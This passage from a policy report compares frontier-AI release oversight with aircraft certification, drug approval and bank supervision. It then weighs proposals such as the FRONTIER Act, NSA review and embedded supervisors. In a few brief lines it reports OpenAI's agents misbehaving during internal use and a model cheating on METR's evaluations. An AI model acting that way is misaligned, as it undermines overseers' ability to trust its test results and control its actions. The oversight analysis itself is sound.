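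A company that promises nothing, as in ARI's example, seems less likely among the leading developers, since their customers and staff would notice. A more realistic danger is that a developer gradually loosens its framework and publishes a reasonable-sounding justification for each change.

Singer and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They call SB 53 a first step and want California to build up its evaluators and make sure the state gets enough information about serious incidents. The report discloses that several contributors have ties to organisations with a stake in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the 2025 California report, is now an Anthropic trustee. Another writer works for Transluce, which assesses OpenAI's models, and an adviser to the project has since joined OpenAI.

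The three states' laws could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. If an Illinois auditor found in 2028 that a developer had misapplied its own threshold, the developer would have to publish that finding, with redactions. California's attorney general could then use it as evidence in a case under SB 53 without waiting for a whistleblower.

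## Aircraft, medicines and banks: what delegated and direct approval have produced

Aircraft, medicines and banks can also harm strangers, and governments have spent decades working out who should judge whether they are safe. In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees approve much of an aircraft's design on its behalf. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides for itself whether a company may sell a new drug. Bank supervisors let a bank run its own business, but they watch it closely and can intervene.

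| Step | Aircraft | Medicines | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | FAA | FDA | Regulators |
| Test | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Bank and supervisors |
| Decide | FAA, often through the manufacturer's employees | FDA | Bank, within the regulator's limits |
| Block | FAA can refuse a certificate | FDA can refuse approval | Supervisors can restrict the bank's business |
| Overturn | FAA can ground the aircraft | FDA can withdraw approval | Regulators can close the bank |

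### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

An airliner can't carry passengers in the US until the FAA certifies its design. To save staff, the FAA authorises manufacturers such as Boeing to set up units of their own employees, who check designs and sign findings for the FAA. Boeing pays and manages them, but they are supposed to represent the FAA when they sign. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

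The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as the latest variant of a design from 1967. Its new software, MCAS, could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered it more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, which crashed and killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people.

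The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and drew on about 600,000 pages of records for *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff blamed Boeing's engineering and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), they also named production pressure and a culture of concealment among five main causes.

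In a 2012 simulator session, years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". The safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the session, but the FAA did not hear about it. Boeing later made MCAS about four times as powerful, and key FAA staff were still relying on the earlier description.

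In a 2016 Boeing survey of the delegated staff, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to make MCAS look minor, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training to move to the MAX.

Both Boeing and the FAA suggested afterwards that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months, the rules needed fixing. The audits Illinois will require of AI developers have the same weakness, because a developer could comply and still be unsafe.

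Delegation doesn't explain everything that went wrong. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to handle the problem, and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, later than China and the EU. The FAA had the information and the authority to act sooner, but judged the risk acceptable for a few months.

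A near miss the day before the Lion Air crash could also have helped. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit of the same plane worked out how to cut power to the system, and the flight landed safely. The captain reported some of the warnings he had seen but not how the crew had regained control, so the next crew didn't know. OpenAI lost a similar opportunity when it missed the early signs of its agents' misbehaviour in May 2026.

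### What the 2020 reform changed

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act for it. It must review the most critical design features itself, including assumptions about how pilots will react, before it can delegate that work. Manufacturers must disclose any system that can change a plane's flight path without a pilot's command. A company can be fined if its managers interfere with the employees who act for the FAA.

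Few new airliner designs have gone through the process since, so it's hard to tell how well the reform works. In February 2024, an expert panel that the Act created found that Boeing had made its delegated staff more independent but could still retaliate against them through pay and layoff rankings. A month earlier, a door plug had blown off a MAX in flight because bolts were missing. A better design review would not have caught this manufacturing fault.

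An AI developer's internal safety staff have even less protection than Boeing's. No regulator approves the appointment of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, and none of them signs anything on the public's behalf. Giving them that status would help only if they also had a duty to report bad results directly to a regulator, because Boeing's employees had the status and still did not pass on the most important result.

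### How the FDA decides

A drug company also runs its own tests, but it has less freedom than an AI developer to choose which results to disclose. It needs the FDA's permission before it first gives a new drug to people, and it must submit its trial plans. To sell the drug, it generally has to show that the drug is safe and effective in at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, although faster routes to approval often require less. FDA staff can then reanalyse the raw data.

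If the evidence on a medicine is unclear, the FDA doesn't approve it. Anthropic applied a similar rule to its own models until February 2026. The FDA's rule is easier to keep because the company that loses money when the evidence is unclear isn't the one applying the rule.

The drawback is delay. Before 1992 the FDA had no deadlines, and patients and drug companies complained that it was too slow. Congress then let it charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the FDA promised to decide on 90% of applications within a target time. The target is six months for the most important drugs and, since 1997, ten months for most others. If the FDA misses too many targets, it risks losing the fees.

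Drug approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, attribute about two-thirds of the drop to the fee laws. Those laws introduced extra staff and deadlines at the same time, so some of the gain must have come from the staff. If lawmakers gave the EU's small AI Office a deadline but no more money, it would get only one of these two changes.

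### Did the deadlines make approvals less safe?

Deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Once the six-month target applied, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four. By month eight, the approval rate had dropped by a factor of almost twelve. There was no such peak before the deadlines. Approving a drug after its target date didn't count towards the FDA's record of meeting its targets, so reviewers had less reason to hurry once the date had passed.

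*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined whether hurried approvals were worse by comparing drugs approved shortly before a deadline with all the others. A drug counted as having a severe safety problem if it left the market for safety reasons or later received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious label. Such problems occurred in 14% of near-deadline drugs and 3% of the rest.

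The FDA then pointed out errors in the data. Carpenter admitted to leaving out four or five warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. His corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, were 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of the 226 others, or about 13 drugs and 11 drugs. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few cases, reclassifying a handful of drugs could change the result substantially.

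The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease each one treated, its novelty and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Data from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may be because reviewers had less time at the end to discuss warning labels and plans for managing risk.

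Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious explanations. After correcting the data and adding controls, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an FDA economist defending his employer's record, but that doesn't make the criticism wrong.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), a later study by other researchers, supports a smaller effect. It followed 222 drugs and other treatments approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved near a deadline had safety events at 1.9 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). Safety events were a broader measure that included FDA safety announcements. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports 123 such events, of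 which only three were withdrawals.

The same study found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events, so a fast review isn't necessarily careless. Reviewers can probably approve a drug quickly when the evidence is clear, while difficult cases take all the available time. That might also explain part of the deadline effect, because a difficult drug is more likely both to reach the deadline and to have safety problems later. Deadlines probably did some harm, but how much is very uncertain.

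This matters for AI because most of the proposed review periods are short and fixed. Under the June 2026 executive order, for instance, a US government reviewer who still has unanswered questions on day 30 has no right to more time. It would be safer to let reviewers extend the period for a stated reason, and to publish how often they do.

### The cost of waiting

Slow approval also kills people, because patients die waiting for drugs that work. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that faster access under the fee laws saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. Their extreme upper bound for the harm was about 56,000 life-years lost. To get that figure, they attributed every later safety withdrawal to the laws and assumed that nobody benefited from the withdrawn drugs.

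On these numbers, faster approval saved at least three times as many life-years as it lost. Critics have since argued that the harm estimate, which was meant as an upper bound, used poor data and was much too low, particularly for Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew after studies linked it to heart attacks.

If hurrying caused the whole difference in Carpenter's corrected figures, then without it the 88 near-deadline drugs would have had about four severe problems, the ordinary 5% rate, instead of 13. Delaying all 88 by two months might then have prevented the other nine, with about 20 months of delay to a drug for each problem prevented. That much delay would be worthwhile for another cholesterol pill but terrible for the first effective treatment for a deadly cancer.

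No such estimate exists for holding back a frontier AI model. The benefits of earlier release are harder to count, and a company can often keep selling its previous model in the meantime. But the drug evidence shows why a regulator shouldn't treat every delay as harmless. A regulator usually gets the blame for a dangerous product it approved and very little for a useful one it delayed, so it may be too cautious in cases where a developer would release too soon.

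### Banks: seeing the problem and not acting in time

Dario Amodei cited bank supervision as a model when he proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that these evaluators lack what makes bank supervisors effective. A bank can't stop paying its supervisors if it dislikes their findings. Supervisors also have graded powers, which they use constantly at the mild end and rarely at the drastic end. They can ask a question, issue a warning or an order, freeze a product, block a dividend or withdraw the bank's licence.

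Two failures in March 2023 showed the limits of this system. The first was Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), whose assets had roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and by the next morning they had asked for another $100 billion. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

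Seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had started preparing an enforcement agreement in 2022 but hadn't issued it after more than seven months. They kept collecting evidence and seeking consensus, partly because the Federal Reserve had shifted towards lighter supervision. Meanwhile, SVB had changed the assumptions in its risk model, which made its exposure to interest rates look smaller without reducing it.

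Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, collapsed nine days after SVB, and UBS bought it in a government-arranged rescue. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had been attentive. According to its own report, it conducted 108 on-site reviews of Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022, which produced 382 demands for improvement. FINMA rated 113 of those as high or critical risks. It had also completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank since 2012.

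FINMA concluded that it needed stronger tools, including the power to fine banks and to hold named senior managers responsible. Those would probably help, but FINMA had never used its most drastic power, which was to close the bank. Closing a bank as large as Credit Suisse could have caused the panic FINMA was trying to prevent, and the bank's managers surely knew that. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department showed that it could order a drastic step against an AI company within hours, but it had no milder measure ready to use first.

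Supervisors at both banks were good at finding problems but poor at setting a point at which they had to act. A rule written in advance could have made escalation automatic. For example, a bank that left a critical finding unresolved for six months would have had to stop growing until it fixed the problem, unless a senior official publicly signed an exception. Supervisors would still have needed judgment to decide which findings were critical, but they couldn't have indefinitely postponed deciding whether to act on them.

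Voluntary supervision can also be a first step towards a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of New York's clearing house, an association of banks that predated the Federal Reserve. If there were rumours about a member, the association would look into that bank's condition, and it had the power to suspend or expel members. Expulsion was a serious penalty because a bank needed the others to settle its payments. AI developers have no comparable need for each other, so the White House accord gives them much less reason to comply.

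### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

These industries have much better tests than frontier AI does. Two reviewers with the same trial data will usually agree on whether a drug lowered blood pressure, though they may disagree about whether the side effects are worth it. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored the model's cheating. A regulator with the FDA's powers would still have to choose between very different numbers, with billions of dollars at stake.

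Aviation regulators also learn from decades of flights, accidents and near misses, whereas AI regulators have very little evidence about the disasters they most want to prevent. Suppose developers had released 40 frontier models without a catastrophe, and each release carried the same independent risk. A risk as high as 7% per release would still produce a clean record about one time in 20, so the record couldn't rule out a risk far higher than airline passengers would accept. New models are also more capable than old ones, so even a long clean record might not apply to the next release.

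AI models change much faster than drugs or aircraft. At the pace of OpenAI's releases in autumn 2026, a developer would produce roughly four new models during one ten-month review. A regulator might keep up by approving a developer's testing process and then checking only what changed in each model. But the 737 MAX shows the risk of that approach, because the FAA certified it as a variant of an older plane and paid too little attention to the new software.

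Another difference is that companies need permission to sell a drug, operate an airliner or take deposits, so a regulator can block them by doing nothing. A developer in the US or EU can release a model unless someone stops it. The need for permission also gives regulators access to information. A drug company hands over its data because it can't get approval otherwise, while AI testing institutes have to rely mostly on developers' goodwill.

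Even a licence would protect the public less than it does for medicines. The FDA largely removes the danger when it rejects a dangerous drug, but if a regulator blocks a dangerous AI model, another developer may release something similar within months. Attackers also start looking for ways around a model's safeguards on the day it comes out, whereas people don't usually try to defeat the safety features of their medicine.

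Regulating AI should be easier than supervising banks in one respect. Delaying an unreleased model doesn't cause a run on the developer or strand customers who depend on it, so a regulator can use its strongest power early with less risk. That advantage shrinks after release. Once hospitals and power companies have built their systems around a model, withdrawing it could itself endanger people, and officials may hesitate for the same reason FINMA did.

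## Proposals for dividing the decision

Most proposals take at least one of the five steps away from the developer, but they disagree about which one. To compare them, suppose a developer has finished testing a model and can't rule out that it would help a novice make a known pathogen. A rival will launch a similar model in two weeks. The chief executive thinks the safeguards are good enough and wants to release before the rival does, but the outside evaluator thinks the safeguards are inadequate. At most American developers today, the chief executive's decision would stand.

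### Who should set the acceptable risk?

The chief executive and the evaluator may disagree about what the model can do and how often its safeguards fail. These are technical questions that more testing could help settle. They may also disagree about how much risk the public should bear in return for the model's benefits, which is a value judgment. Two experts could agree that a model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an epidemic and still disagree about whether to release it. A virologist knows more than most people about the size of the risk, but has no better claim than anyone else to decide whether the public should accept it.

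Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) build on this distinction in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. They suggest stating the limit directly, for example as the maximum number of percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. The developer then works out which abilities would push a model past the limit and tests for those. They want companies to define such limits for now, but argue that regulators should ultimately do so.

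They acknowledge that nobody can estimate these risks reliably, which is the main difficulty. In the example, the developer might put the added yearly chance of an epidemic at 1 in 100,000 and the evaluator at 1 in 500. If the public limit is 1 in 10,000, the developer can claim that the risk is below it and the evaluator that the risk is above it. The authority would therefore also have to decide how to treat doubt. If it required the highest credible estimate to be below the limit, the developer would have to wait.

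A risk limit for each model also doesn't cap the total risk. If the limit were a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and the industry released 40 models a year, all just within it, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 3.9% a year. A public authority would probably need to set a limit for the whole industry and divide it up.

Surveys show support for a public role but give little evidence about who people want to judge a particular model. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Someone could hold that view and still want private experts to do the testing.

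Schuett and colleagues (2023) surveyed 92 experts at AI companies, universities and civil society groups, and 51 replied. Of those, 98% agreed that developers should commission outside audits and test for dangerous capabilities before release. This is strong support for outside checks within a small, hand-picked group, but it doesn't show that respondents would give auditors a veto.

### A government licence

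Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release and share information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. The developer could generally release the model only after following the NSA's recommendations. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace this review.

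In the example, the NSA would decide, and the rival would also have to wait if the law covered its model. The chief executive would then no longer lose customers by being careful, which is a big advantage over rules that bind only one company.

Under the bill, a developer can release its model if the NSA misses its deadline, whereas a drug stays off the market if the Food and Drug Administration misses a target date. The hardest cases usually take longest, so the models that most need a decision could be released without one. The bill covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but apparently not a model that escapes its developer's control. The review also comes too late to prevent harm from internal testing.

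An earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put compulsory testing in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A regulator could also license training runs, which would cover developers' internal use of their models. Because the model wouldn't exist yet, the regulator would mostly be judging the developer's precautions.

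### Private regulators that developers must hire

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that the government decide what results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. Competition should encourage the regulators to find better and cheaper methods, and the government wouldn't need to employ enough specialists to supervise every developer itself.

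In the example, the private regulator could overrule the chief executive within days, since it would already know the company. But the developer chose that regulator and could hire a more lenient one next year. The government is supposed to prevent this by taking away the licences of regulators that get bad results, which is difficult when the result that matters is a rare disaster. Suppose a lax regulator allows a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe and a strict one allows 0.2%. The lax regulator would still have a 90% chance of going five years without a catastrophe, compared with 99% for the strict one. To tell them apart, the government would have to repeat some of the regulators' tests and study near misses.

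### A stop inside the company

Rosenbacke and colleagues want to put an independent supervisor inside each developer. The supervisor would have an employee's access and could stop a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting AI agents work outside an isolated test environment

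An independent body would pay the supervisors from a pooled fund. The person with the power to order a stop would not report to the chief executive. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then the board, then the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The supervisor could order a short emergency stop, which only the independent body could extend, and the developer would have a right to a fast appeal.

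If each stage took three days, the independent body would receive the evaluator's objection after six days and rule on it by day nine, before the rival's launch. Unless the contract covered uncertain cases, the chief executive could argue that nobody had shown the model to be above the stated level, so the supervisor had no power to stop it. The list would therefore need to include models that the tests can't show to be below that level.

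The plan could start with a contract rather than a new law, but Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a contract would be weakest when it is most needed, because a developer told to stop a project worth years of work could withdraw or move the work to another country. They suggest that the power to stop projects should take effect only once enough developers have signed, and that insurers, cloud providers and customers should refuse to deal with unsupervised developers. That might work, but the independent body doesn't exist yet. Three of the four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could benefit if developers adopted parts of the plan.

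OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would also let people inside the company stop a training run, but they are senior managers who share the company's interest in finishing it. Staff would have to make a safety case before training continued, so "cannot rule out" would count against continuing. The proposal doesn't cover releases, so it wouldn't help the evaluator in the example. If OpenAI extended it to releases, the chief executive would have to persuade the head of safety, and a good safety case would have to answer the evaluator's objection.

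### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports it and describes it as embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier and give it prompt access to records, staff and systems when it asks, but doesn't require them to give it a permanent place inside the company.

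The bill divides the steps among four parties. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security sets minimum rules for safety frameworks and licenses the verifiers. The developer writes its own thresholds and decides on releases. The verifier judges whether the developer's precautions are adequate, and the Commerce Secretary can stop a model in an emergency.

Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years need a verifier. Developers in the tier below need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks, similar to the one Illinois will require. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* highlights this difference because only the verifier has to judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough.

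Several requirements would make a verifier stronger than today's embedded evaluators. It must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't edit or delay the government's copy. Each report must list any limits on the verifier's access. The assessment also covers internal use, where OpenAI's agents caused trouble in July.

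Under the bill, the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be poorly protected, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. This gives verifiers a reason to report weaknesses, though they might also protect themselves by recommending far too many fixes. The bill shields them from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so losing the licence would be the main penalty for careless work.

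The standard for adequate precautions is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a private verifier applying it would be making a value judgment for the public. Suppose a model is expected to bring $60 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of killing 500,000 people, or 5,000 expected deaths. A verifier that values each life at $10 million would put the expected harm at $50 billion and pass the model. Another verifier with the same test results might treat deaths in a mass catastrophe as twice as bad, put the harm at $100 billion, and fail it. Congress or the Under Secretary could reduce this problem by setting the values that every verifier must use.

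If a verifier concludes that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend training, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order expires after 45 days, and a final order expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. Each order must explain its basis and how the developer can get it lifted. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Anthropic had none of these protections when Commerce made it withdraw Fable 5 in June.

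The bill would also make this the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official might still try to use export controls and give a different reason, such as foreign access.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make developers fix problems earlier, before a catastrophe is imminent. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly finds that officials would see a lot but could act only on large events. The bill's text supports these criticisms for ordinary problems. A developer must reply to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier must say whether the reply is adequate. But this part of the bill sets fines only for breaches such as refusing access or failing to file reports, not for ignoring the recommendations. Miranda Bogen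 of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, similarly says of outside testing in general that testers can't change how companies behave "without a complementary suite of tools".

The emergency power may be broader than these critics assume. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster on the scale set in California's law. Under this wording, only the risk has to be imminent, not the disaster, so a 20% chance that a model would help someone start an epidemic could qualify on the day of release, though a court might read "imminent" more narrowly.

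The bill's future is uncertain. Its original text would stop states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and targets the laws in California, New York and Illinois. An earlier draft proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

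On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would let stronger state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the start of December and that she may go ahead without him. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but a bill will still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

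### Should the people who know the model best decide?

The opposing view is that developers should keep the final say. Wang (2026) disagrees but fairly presents the argument for it in *Final Authority in AI Governance*. According to this argument, developers understand their models' abilities and failures better than anyone else, see new dangers first, and can act before those dangers spread, whereas outsiders have to be told what to look for.

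This is a good argument for letting developers run tests and stop their own models. It is a weaker argument for letting them decide on release when the tests cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, because the developer is then guessing too.

Wang would give the final say over particular uses to deployers, the organisations that use a model in their work. A hospital would decide whether a model could change a prescription without a doctor's approval, and a bank whether it could send money. He argues that the deployer knows the local rules and is accountable for mistakes, while a developer making these decisions would have "authority without consequence". Wang works for a company and promotes his own system for recording such decisions, but the argument makes sense for ordinary business uses.

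Wang's proposal doesn't work for the pathogen example, where the person using the model is the attacker and the people who die never agreed to anything. Wang accepts this limit and would leave control of dangerous capabilities to developers and others upstream of the user. His proposal would therefore apply only after someone else had decided that the model was safe enough to release.

### Two weeks to decide

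The table shows how each proposal would apply to the example, assuming that OpenAI's rule also covers releases. Some of the times are estimates because not all the proposals set deadlines.

| Proposal | Who decides on the release | How fast | On what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public risk limit | Developer, within the limit | Days | Mainly its own risk estimates |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | 30 to 60 days | The model, the developer's tests and plans, and the NSA's own review |
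| Private regulators | The regulator the developer hired | Days to weeks | Whatever access its rules require |
| Supervisor inside the developer | Supervisor, then an independent body | Hours for an emergency stop | What an employee can see |
| Safety case | Senior managers, each with a veto | Days to weeks | A written argument by company staff |
| FRONTIER Act | Chief executive, unless the Commerce Secretary steps in | Up to 72 hours for a referral, then no fixed deadline | The verifier's findings and any Commerce assessment |
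| Developer keeps the final say | Chief executive | At once | Everything the company knows |
| Deployer decides on uses | Chief executive for the release, customers for their own uses | After release for each use | What the developer discloses, and local conditions |

What happens during a dispute matters as much as who wins it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the chief executive could release the model while the dispute continued. If the verifier found that the precautions were no longer adequate but didn't call the risk imminent, the developer would have 21 days to respond to the government, and that deadline would fall a week after the rival's launch. Under the American AI Security Act, the model would stay off the market until the NSA finished or ran out of time. The supervisor could briefly hold the model while the independent body reviewed the evidence.

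A short hold causes little loss if someone can use the time to run a better test. In the earlier illustration, with a 20% chance of danger, releasing the model has an expected loss of 20 and holding it back indefinitely has an expected loss of 8. If a 30-day hold causes a loss of 1 when the model is safe, its expected loss is 0.8. If the hold also allows a test that is right 95% of the time, following the result adds an expected loss of 1.4, for a total of 2.2. The advantage shrinks if the rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, which is a good reason for any power to stop releases to cover both companies.

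If no better test is available within 30 days, the hold only postpones the choice. Someone then has to decide whether a 20% chance of danger is acceptable, and neither the chief executive nor the evaluator has a mandate from the people who would bear that risk.
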